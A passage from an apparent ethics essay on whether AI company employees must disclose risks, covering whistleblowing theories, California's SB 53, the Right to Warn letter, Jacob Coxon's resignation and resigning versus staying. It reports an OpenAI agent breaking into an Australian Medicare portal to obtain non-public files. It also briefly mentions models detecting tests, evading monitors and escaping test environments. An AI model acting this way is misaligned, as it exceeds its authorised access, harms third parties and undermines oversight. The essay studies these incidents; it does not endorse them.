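Davis, as quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, concludes that the whistleblower's duty comes from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his theory, an employee must speak when she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she publicly reveals what she knows. Davis adds that these beliefs must be justified and true, but the theory does not require the disclosure to succeed.

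In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) replies that the paradoxes come from misunderstanding the standard view or misreading its model cases, including the Challenger disaster and the Pinto. He also thinks complicity theory has a worse problem. Governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers even though a disclosure can damage a company's reputation and lead to its workers losing their jobs. If whistleblowing were mainly a way for employees to avoid complicity in wrongdoing, it would be hard to see why anyone else should accept that harm.

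Kline's first point is at least partly right. The standard theory's conditions for justified disclosure are meant to be sufficient, so a justified case that falls outside them doesn't refute it. A whistleblower who fails may still have had good evidence beforehand that she would succeed. The missing harm is a harder problem for the theory, because Boisjoly seems to have had a strong reason to testify that had little to do with preventing injuries.

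His second point is weaker, because the public's reason for protecting whistleblowers can differ from a whistleblower's reason for speaking. Courts, for example, want witnesses because their testimony is useful, but a witness may testify because she refuses to take part in a lie.

### Where the theories disagree

The two theories lead to the following conclusions, assuming the danger is serious and the employee has already tried internal channels. De George's prevention condition appears here in its weaker form.

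| Employee | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training engineer with no secret evidence | May speak | Must speak, if the company's work really is a serious wrong and he has good reason to think so |
| Safety tester with a concealed result that a regulator would probably act on | Must speak | Must speak |
| Safety tester with a concealed result that nobody would act on | May speak | Must speak |
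| Accountant who finds the same result in a budget file, when a regulator would probably act | Must speak | Probably need not speak |

The engineer contributes more directly to the danger than almost anyone, so Davis's theory seems to demand a lot of him. But it's unclear what he would reveal. If he told the public that he was afraid and then went back to train the next model, he would contribute as much to the danger as before. Complicity gives him a better reason to stop working than to speak. The section on resignation discusses that option.

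The tester's case is different because her silence helps to deceive people. The company's summary is credible partly because outsiders believe that competent staff ran the tests. If she corrects the summary, she stops contributing to the deception, even if nobody acts on the correction. She can also appeal to the public's claim, discussed in the previous section, to know about the risks it bears. Oxford University Press lists a related view that whistleblowing is justified whenever it increases people's autonomy.

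De George gives the better answer about the accountant. It would be odd if she could ignore proof of a deadly danger because she only does the budgets. Davis's theory also applies only to current insiders, so an employee could escape the duty by resigning while keeping all the knowledge that made her disclosure valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar objection, that many people find the theory counterintuitive because it implies that Edward Snowden wasn't a whistleblower.

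The most plausible position combines parts of both theories. An employee can have a duty to disclose because they are able to prevent serious harm or because they are helping to conceal it. Neither reason gives the engineer a clear duty to go public.

### What professional codes require

Professional codes support the tester more than the engineer. Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, cites a textbook's reading of the US engineering code, on which "the health, safety, and welfare of the public are to be placed first". The code ranks the duty to the employer lower. In its own code, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, asks computing professionals to report signs of system risks that might cause harm. It recognises that they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders don't act, but warns that careless reports can do damage.

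A duty to report signs of risk is broader than De George's duty, because a sign needn't convince an impartial observer. It is also easier to satisfy, because an employee can often report a sign to her manager. But the codes have little practical force at AI companies, because many AI researchers belong to no professional body that could discipline them and don't need a licence to work. The codes also don't help an employee decide whether the company's critics or its leaders are right about what is good for the public.

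### How much an employee has to sacrifice

The obligation De George describes depends partly on how disclosure affects the whistleblower, and the harm can be serious. Bouville cites interviews by Rothschild and Miethe in which two-thirds of whistleblowers had lost their jobs or been forced to retire, and 84% suffered severe depression or anxiety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the legal costs to Shultz and his family at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

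These figures probably exaggerate the risk of raising a concern, because researchers are unlikely to count an employee as a whistleblower if her manager thanks her and fixes the problem. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) looks at what had discouraged people who eventually spoke anyway. Social consequences discouraged at least 14 of the 30, and retaliation at least 13. Doubt that anyone would act discouraged 12 of the 17 for whom there was enough evidence to tell. Concern about the effect on the organisation discouraged only two, but loyalty may discourage more people than that suggests, since the sample leaves out anyone it kept silent.

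Bouville thinks that these costs make it dishonest to call whistleblowing a duty. A reader could sell her house and all her belongings and save more lives with the money than most whistleblowers do. Hardly anyone does this, so in his view people who demand ruinous sacrifices from whistleblowers are imposing a rule that they don't follow themselves. He also rejects the excuse that an employee has a duty to her family to keep her job, which he considers a personal interest disguised as an obligation.

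Bouville's argument works against a duty to speak whatever the sacrifice, but it doesn't rule out a duty when the sacrifice is smaller. Employees of an AI company also aren't in the position of a stranger with a house to sell. They are paid to do the dangerous work, and some of them are the only people who know a particular fact. His complaint about families also seems too harsh. A parent whose children depend on her salary, or whose right to live in the country depends on her job, isn't inventing an obligation.

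Employees differ in how much money they can afford to lose. Someone with $6 million could bear to give up $1 million, though it would be painful, while a contractor without savings may be unable to pay a lawyer to write even one letter. The risk also depends on how the employee discloses. An employee who can't be expected to risk her career by talking to a newspaper may still have a duty to report anonymously, if she can do so safely.

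### Confidentiality agreements and Kokotajlo's equity

Most employees have promised in writing to keep their company's secrets, and the promise usually has a good purpose. A company couldn't share its research with its staff if any of them might sell it to a rival, and some AI secrets would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

But a promise doesn't bind a person regardless of what it requires. Delmas calls the opposite view implausible, even though she is writing about government secrets, where the case for silence is usually stronger than in business. The mechanic in the taxi may warn the passengers about the brakes even if he has promised his employer never to discuss its cars. The tester's promise gives her a reason to disclose no more than she has to. She can reveal that the model evaded its monitor without publishing the method it used, and choose a recipient who will keep the details private.

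A non-disparagement agreement is harder to defend because it restricts even criticism that reveals no secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company's exit documents asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million, most of his family's wealth.

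After press reports about the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit documents and released former employees from them unless the promise was mutual. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Kokotajlo therefore kept his shares, but he couldn't have known he would when he refused to sign.

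Promises obtained this way have little moral force. A company that offers extra money for silence at least gives something in return, but these employees had already earned their equity. Someone who signed because her family needed the money did nothing shameful. If lives later depended on her speaking, she would have had a strong case for doing so, though she would still have borne the legal risk.

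Kokotajlo's choice is admirable, but that doesn't mean everyone in his position had to make it. When he gave up the money to remain free to speak, he did not yet have any particular disclosure to make, so De George's two conditions for an obligation could hardly apply.

### What California's law protects

*California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, by Digital Watch, describes the state's SB 53 as a response to, among other things, insiders' complaints about such exit agreements. The law took effect in January 2026. Under its whistleblower section, reproduced by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or make her sign a contract that prevents them. To be protected, she must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to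 public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definitions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
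- commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Human extinction would easily exceed these thresholds, but some routes to it might fall outside the law. Gradual disempowerment involves no single incident. If a group used an obedient model to seize power, the group would be directing the model, so the model wouldn't be acting without oversight.

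A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies this definition as the unclear point in the law. On a broad reading, it could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can count as a critical safety incident. On a narrow reading, it might include only part of the safety team. A tester is almost certainly covered, but a court may have to decide whether a pre-training engineer is. Contractors aren't covered, although companies often hire them to test models.

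The law gives more help to employees who report a violation. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as the California Legislature passed it, forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. According to LawAI, the law protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a breach of this rule to the authorities. This may be the tester's best option, because she only has to show that the published summary was misleading, not that the model could kill anyone.

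These protections cover disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who reports, and inform their officers and directors every quarter.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once she has shown that her disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, which helps her considerably. The official fine deters companies much less, since it is at most $10,000 per violation, or about half a percent of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. LawAI also doubts that the recipients could do much with a report. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when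 a danger breaks no law, and no federal agency has established authority over these risks.

### European and federal rules

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people, including contractors and, as LawAI points out, family members, which matters where both partners in a couple work in AI. The directive covers breaches of EU law, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. Since the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, an employee could report that her company hasn't done so. The directive can also protect people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. It gives much less help to someone whose only complaint is that the law allows the work to continue.

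In the United States, a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, is still pending. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and it would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Until something like it passes, an employee outside California may depend on her state's general rules or her employer's policy. Employer policies can be narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes xAI's policy, which allows staff to go to government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". That might not include a danger that is urgent but still years away.

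### What a reasonable belief requires

Where a law requires a reasonable belief, the employee generally has to believe that what she reports is true and have grounds that could convince a sensible person with her knowledge. She doesn't have to be right, and not every expert has to agree with her. If they all had to agree, the law would protect nobody who reported a new kind of danger.

This standard is less demanding than De George's evidence condition, since a sensible person could believe something without being able to convince an impartial observer. The law can therefore protect an employee who has no duty to speak. But her belief must still concern something the law covers. In California she needs reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger. The engineer's opinion that superintelligence would probably end badly may not be specific enough, because it doesn't identify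 anything his company does differently from its rivals. He could reasonably hold that opinion, though, and the legislature listed loss of control among its concerns when it passed SB 53.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises this difficulty for a US government project, where similar wording applies to contractors. A "substantial and specific danger" may be hard to prove because experts disagree so much about the risks. The paper describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The engineer would have a better chance under that test, but would still need grounds for thinking that his disclosure would help.

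Under the California law, an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI warns that someone who reports an honest but poorly supported fear could lose her anonymity and have no claim under this section of the law if the company punishes her. Before reporting, she would be wise to write down what she saw, when she saw it and which innocent explanations she has ruled out, separately from what she fears it means.

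## What employees know that the public does not

The second premise of the risk-to-duty argument is that the employee has relevant information or standing that outsiders lack. Working at a frontier AI company may not be enough to meet this condition. An insider who speaks out could be revealing a secret test result or just giving an opinion that a well-read outsider could also have reached.

### Four things an employee might disclose

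An employee can disclose facts about a company's AI systems, facts about its conduct, her colleagues' views, or her own opinion. Suppose the company has promised to test every new model's hacking ability before its own staff use it. She could reveal that a model broke into another firm's computers, that managers skipped the promised test, or that most of her team privately thinks the next model will be too dangerous to build. She could also say that she thinks the company ought to stop.

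The break-in adds the most to public knowledge, because outsiders could not discover it just by reasoning about AI. Investigators can check it against the logs, and the other firm can repair its computers. An employee who knows about it can have a duty to tell the people who are in danger or can fix the problem, whatever she thinks about the risk of extinction. She should also explain how the test worked, since a result from an unusual setup can mislead people.

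If a company claims to have run ten safety tests but ran only six, outsiders have reason to doubt its other safety claims, even though the skipped tests are not direct evidence of how dangerous the model is. This can support a duty to correct the record, especially for staff whose own work made the false claim believable. Employees should first check whether the company had an innocent reason, such as replacing an old test with a better one.

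The fears of an employee's colleagues are evidence of danger only if they are well grounded, but they are better evidence of whether the company's public statements are sincere. If an executive told legislators that the safety team was satisfied when most of it wasn't, a member of the team could have a duty to correct the statement. Without such a deception, the duty is much weaker. Her colleagues may also have spoken to her in confidence, but she can mostly avoid betraying that confidence by reporting roughly how many people are worried without naming them.

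An employee's own judgement adds little unless she explains what it is based on. Years of training models may have taught her things she can't easily put into words, but listeners can't examine her experience. She may share her opinion, and she should answer honestly if a legislator asks for it. Requiring everyone with a serious worry to publicise it would be too demanding.

### The Right to Warn letter

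Eleven people from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind signed the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* of 4 June 2024. Six signed anonymously. Five of the 13 still worked at the companies, and of those only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

As the first section mentioned, the signatories claimed that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems and the risks. They asked the companies for four commitments:

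1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with money that people have already earned;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets;
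4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request goes furthest, because it covers confidential material. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing such material unnecessarily and should raise concerns through an anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to raise concerns publicly.

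Most of the information the signatories described would be facts about systems, but their letter contains no such facts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) predicted that readers hoping for shocking allegations would be disappointed. In the accompanying press coverage, Daniel Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The article points out that confidentiality agreements could explain why the signatories said so little.

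The claim that important secrets exist is hard to assess without seeing them, but later events have made it more credible. As an earlier section described, Anthropic ran contractors' chats for 11 months without its bioweapon filters, which no outsider could have known. Readers can also support the four requests without sharing the signatories' fears, because employees with reassuring information would be freer to speak too.

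The claim is about companies, though, not about each of their employees. A company can hold a lot of hidden information about risk while a particular engineer knows almost none of it. The letter therefore supports the second premise for some employees but doesn't show which ones.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate under so much competitive pressure, but didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't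 make such decisions alone.

His most famous claim was that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before the decade is over. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. But Financial Express (2026) quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", which suggests that the fear is less widespread than his first claim implies.

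Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. In the same post, mentioned in earlier sections, he gave his estimate of more than 10% and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are generally more worried. He said that current methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them, and that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors.

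In a second post, reproduced by Financial Express, Hubinger clarified that he thinks "the risk from present models is low". He is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he says is happening faster than Anthropic expected.

This distinction matters a lot for the second premise, because no employee has seen a superintelligence. Someone who works with today's models has direct evidence about a risk that Hubinger considers low, but only indirect evidence about the one he fears. She may know better than outsiders how quickly AI is speeding up research, but beyond that she relies on the same general reasoning as everyone else.

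For the same reason, Hubinger's remark that there is no plan is probably more useful to the public than his 10% estimate. A reader could reach a similar percentage from published arguments, and informed people would dispute it. But as head of alignment science, Hubinger is unusually well placed to know whether his company has a plan. Even people who think superintelligence is impossible learn from him that a company expecting to build it doesn't yet know how to control it.

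### Whether the public learned anything new

Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, objected that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he revealed nothing non-public about their practices. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, similarly complains that Coxon said the companies were moving too fast but shared no emails or examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and named no project that someone could stop. Another journalist, Taylor Lorenz, feared that such general alarm would lead to "terrible policy".

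Coxon has conceded much of this. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead the company to do later. He had worked there for only four months and could have missed something, but he can't have been disclosing wrongdoing he hadn't seen.

The one fact he mentioned about the systems was that models detect when someone is testing them, which he said is now an everyday part of working with them. But he gave no details that would let an outsider check how often this happens or how much it changes the results.

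Coxon has since been more specific about what he wants. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that frontier development should slow down and that kill switches might help only in the short term, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. His testimony partly answers Forlini's question about what anyone should do, but it doesn't answer Krietzberg, because a policy proposal isn't evidence of what a company has done.

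Coxon's defenders can reply that information may be public for years without most people knowing it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, and several AI company leaders had published their own estimates. Yet Axios reports that millions of people learned only that week that leading researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026.

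The defenders can add that Coxon gave people a reason to believe the fear is sincere. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so someone who had dismissed earlier warnings as marketing could see that he gained nothing from a higher valuation of the company, though Mills notes that he still owns equity in OpenAI.

However, sincere employees can be wrong. Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer, presumably just as sincere, who was wrongly certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

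The size of the audience isn't evidence for the warning either. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. He also thinks public anger about data centres had prepared people to listen. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) describes an interview in which Coxon attributed the reaction to timing, pointing to the recent incidents of AI systems escaping their test environments.

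Many people who work at AI companies replied to Coxon's post to agree with him, and Zeteo asks what took them so long. He wasn't the only worried insider, but the replies don't show how many staff share his view, since people who agree with a post like this are probably more likely to reply under their own names than people who think it's nonsense. The public would learn much more if a company surveyed its staff anonymously and published the results.

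The reply to the critics therefore seems right. Many people did not know that insiders were sincerely afraid, and that fear bears on whether the public should believe the companies' reassurances. But it is a weak basis for a general duty to speak, because once the public knows that many insiders are afraid, another post from a frightened engineer adds much less. Whether Coxon was a whistleblower depends on whether colleagues' private fears count as non-public information about a danger, and they are at best a borderline case.

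### OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach

An incident in Australia is a much clearer example of something insiders knew and the public didn't. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending for an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files.

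Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

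OpenAI told the agency 84 days after the breach and 29 days after recording it. On 16 September the company published six reports of misaligned behaviour by its models, but apparently left this one out. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI's reporting policy has a slower track for incidents that affect third parties. The public learned of the breach later that month, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it.

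OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). The company didn't need to understand everything about the incident to warn the agency that its portal might be insecure, though some checking was reasonable because a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted this at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

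An OpenAI employee who saw the internal record on 12 August and realised that nobody had told the Australians would have known something the agency couldn't have learned from any book about AI. She could have seen that it mattered without estimating the probability of extinction or deciding whether OpenAI should exist. She should first have asked the security team when it planned to notify the agency. If the team had kept putting it off, she could have sent the agency a confidential message that reached it up to four weeks earlier.

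Her duty would have been fairly ordinary, like telling a neighbour that his back door is open. Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact, so the breach was nowhere near a catastrophe. It matters indirectly for catastrophic risk because it is another case of an agent getting around barriers in pursuit of a harmless goal. A regulator trying to judge how often this happens needs to know about the minor cases too.

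### Information that is dangerous in itself

True information can cause harm when it spreads, a risk Bostrom calls an information hazard. In the Medicare case, Services Australia didn't take the portal offline until the evening of 15 September. If an employee had described the flaw to a newspaper instead of the agency on 10 September, criminals would have had more than five days to look for it. The agency could close the portal, but the newspaper's readers could do nothing useful with the details.

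The stakes are far higher with biological weapons. Suppose an employee discovers a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a dangerous virus. An inspector needs the exact prompt to confirm the problem, but a terrorist could use it to get the instructions. Once it's on the internet, nobody can take it back. This strongly favours a confidential report to a regulator or another body with the expertise to act on it, and the press shouldn't receive the details.

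But a report only helps if the regulator reads it. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox that often received hoaxes and that Services Australia checked once a day. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and it took five days to confirm the flaw. An employee with an urgent report should ask for an acknowledgement and try another official if she doesn't get one. If every authority ignores her, she has a stronger case for telling the press that the danger exists, still without the details that would help an attacker.

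Companies can also misuse this argument by calling any embarrassing document dangerous. One test is whether the document would let an attacker do something he couldn't do already. An email in which a manager cancels a safety test would probably help him very little, unlike a method for producing a virus. Colleagues' fears and an employee's own opinions seldom help an attacker either, so this reason for restraint hardly applies to a post like Coxon's.

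### When many people hold the same information

Suppose 20 employees have seen the same alarming result, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each thinks about it carefully and has only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would help. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. So there is about a 64% chance that at least one judges wrongly and publishes.

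Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when no one is reckless or malicious. Any one of the 20 people can publish and the other 19 can't undo it, so the most mistaken person in effect decides for everyone. It also gets worse as more people know. On the same assumptions, the chance of a harmful publication is 23% with five people and over 99% with 100.

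The 64% figure depends on the employees' judgments being independent. If all 20 relied on the same misleading memo, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one of them publishes could be much closer to 5%.

An employee can reduce the danger by waiting until others agree with her. If publication required two of the 20 to have reached the same conclusion separately, the chance of a mistake would fall from 64% to about 26%, and if it required three, to about 8%. Reporting to a regulator similarly helps because the regulator can form a second opinion before anything becomes public. The curse is hardly any reason for silence when only one person has the information, or when it is already widely known.

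AI companies are in a similar position. If several could build a superintelligence and doing so would be a mistake, the most optimistic company may build it anyway. An executive who tells employees not to rely on their own judgement about a disclosure should therefore be wary of relying on the company's judgement about building a superintelligence, which is far more dangerous.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, toward silence, because the person who discloses bears most of the loss while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose a disclosure would be worth one dollar to each of 8 billion people and would cost the employee $1 million. The world would gain about $8 billion, but she would lose almost $1 million, so any employee in her position who considered only her own interests would stay silent.

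People who care about others may also wait for a colleague to go first. Suppose that publication would do good and all 20 employees know it, but each has only a 2% chance of being willing to accept the personal consequences. The chance that anyone speaks is then about 33%, so the public probably never finds out. These percentages are invented, like the 5%, and nobody seems to have measured which bias is stronger at AI companies. All four of the current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously, which may be a sign of the bias toward silence.

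One of the bills before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers a share of any fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation. This would reduce the financial risk of disclosure for someone with evidence that her company broke a rule. It would not help an employee who knows of a danger that breaks no law, and the prospect of a large payment might tempt some people to see a violation where there isn't one.

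The two biases make colleagues' silence hard to interpret. An employee might notice that 19 other people have seen the same result and said nothing, and conclude that they all think disclosure would do harm. If she is right, she should take their judgement seriously. But if they are silent because they are afraid of losing their jobs, their silence is no evidence of whether disclosure would do good. To find out which it is, she would have to ask some of them, if she can do that safely.

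## Whether to stay, protest or resign

An employee also has to decide whether to stay at the company, whatever she tells people outside it. The risk-to-duty argument concerns only disclosure, so it doesn't help her decide. The answer depends mostly on the effects of her work, which vary a lot between jobs at the same company.

A pre-training researcher makes the next model more capable, which is what people who fear superintelligence want to slow down. A safety researcher tries to make the same model less dangerous, although her results may also help the company sell it. A payroll clerk pays them both. If the clerk resigned, the company could hire another within weeks, and the next model would not be delayed. He may still prefer to work elsewhere, but it would be hard to argue that he must, whereas the two researchers can't so easily dismiss the question of whether to resign.

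*Superintelligenza artificiale*, an Italian article in Punto Informatico on the Palisade interviews, compares the interviewees to a pilot who announces that the plane has about an even chance of arriving and then takes off anyway. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a pilot can cancel the flight but a single researcher can't stop the development of AI. If the plane is going to leave anyway, the passengers might want the worried pilot at the controls. People who stay usually defend themselves in this way, saying that a replacement would care less, that safety work reduces the risk, that a careful company at the front is better than a careless one, and that someone conscientious should be present when the big decisions are made.

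### Whether a replacement would be worse

One commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online plea for AI staff to quit, thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone but still advises staff to stay, because whoever replaced them would probably be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger. Some people in the industry do care less. Qureshi quotes Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, describing a man who thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans do. Sun doesn't think this view is common at the companies.

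Suppose a researcher's work over a year brings the next model forward by ten days. She resigns, the company takes three months to fill her post, and the new person is 80% as productive. The company loses two and a half days while the post is empty and another day and a half over the other nine months. Her resignation therefore delays the model by four days, which is less than the ten she might have hoped for but more than the zero suggested by the claim that someone else would do the work.

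The effect on the whole industry could be larger than four days if she leaves it altogether. If very few people can do her job, her replacement probably comes from another AI company, which must then replace that person, and the industry ends up roughly one researcher short. But people who resign may stay in the industry. Jan Leike and John Schulman both took safety research jobs at Anthropic when they left OpenAI in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*.

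AI companies behave as though their researchers are hard to replace. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure from staff and critics works partly because the companies are scared of losing talent they need. But if AI agents take over more of the research, a researcher's threat to leave will matter less each year.

A researcher's claim that she cares more than her replacement would is relevant only if she acts on that concern. If she trains models as fast as an indifferent researcher and never objects to anything, she adds just as much to the danger. To use this argument honestly, she should be able to name something she did that a typical replacement wouldn't have done.

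### Whether safety work reduces the danger

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, Smartmania reports. This is a better reason for staying than the argument that someone else would do the job if he left, because it rests on a specific benefit of the work and includes a condition for leaving.

Critics doubt that the work does this good. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the vast majority of safety work at AI companies enables or excuses the continued development of ever larger models. Remmelt, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, thinks such research at these companies does more harm than good. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours disagreed in a reply. It believes a job at an AI company can be the best step for some of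 its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety.

Safety research could do harm if it leads a company to release more capable models sooner. Suppose a company will accept a 2% risk of catastrophe from each release, and a new technique cuts the risk from its planned model from 2% to 1%. If the company releases that model as planned, the technique has halved the danger. But the company might instead release a more capable model that carries a 2% risk even with the technique. The danger is then as great as before, and the more capable model has arrived sooner.

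Which of these happens depends on what limits the company's speed. A company that is rushing to match a rival's launch will release its model either way, so the technique only helps. If the company's own worries are holding it back, removing a worry lets it speed up. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI says it recently slowed parts of its development and paused some training over safety concerns, so worries do sometimes slow a company down, which supports part of the critics' argument. Still, everyone should want researchers to end a pause by solving the problem that caused it. The harm comes from techniques that hide a problem, or that fix it in the current model and leave people overconfident about the next.

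Research that finds dangers is easier to defend than research that makes a model look acceptable. If a test shows that a model can evade its monitor, managers have a reason to wait, whereas a filter that satisfies customers gives them a reason to go ahead.

A safety researcher can also look at how her company treats her team. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Leike complained when he left OpenAI that his team was struggling to get computing power, although the company had promised it 20% of the total. If her team doesn't get what her company promised, and its findings have never delayed a release, her main contribution may be to reassure people.

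### Whether a careful company makes the race safer

The race argument is that someone will build the technology anyway, so it had better be someone careful. Every company can say this about its rivals, and so can governments. Axios reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America can't pause because China won't. Rivals can't all be the most careful, and an employee's affection for her own company is poor evidence that it is.

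Even a company that is more careful than its rivals can increase the overall risk by competing with them. Suppose a careless developer would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it had no competition, and a careful one would carry 10% if it won the race. If the careful company competes and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 15%. But competition also makes both companies hurry. If hurrying adds five percentage points to each company's risk, the total returns to 20%, the same as if the careful company had stayed out. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones, but they illustrate why an employee has to ask how much her company speeds up the others, as well as whether it is more careful.

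The difference between companies may also be smaller than their staff think. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi thinks Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture and that OpenAI's problems run deeper. But he finds that even people at Anthropic woefully underestimate the difficulties, and that many expect to muddle through because they are better organised than their rivals.

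Geoffrey Irving, whose pessimism about extinction was noted earlier, doesn't accept that companies are trapped in the race. Smartmania cites his comment to Reuters that they exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. A company that stopped would still have to hope its rivals stopped too. But companies that say stopping would hurt them too much often rely on people hearing a different claim, that stopping wouldn't help.

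Carlsmith joined Anthropic although he objects to private companies having such power over everyone. He accepts only the race argument as a possible justification for trying to build a superintelligence. His position is consistent, because a person can work for a company while wanting laws that would restrain it. But his defence depends on disputed facts about competition, and an employee at a less careful company couldn't simply use the same defence.

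### Influence when the decisions come

An employee who resigns can no longer object in internal meetings, and those meetings may soon matter more. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays reports that AI executives expect a large-scale incident, most likely a cyberattack, and want to shape the rules that politicians turn to afterwards. Worried employees may want to stay so that they have a say in what the executives ask for.

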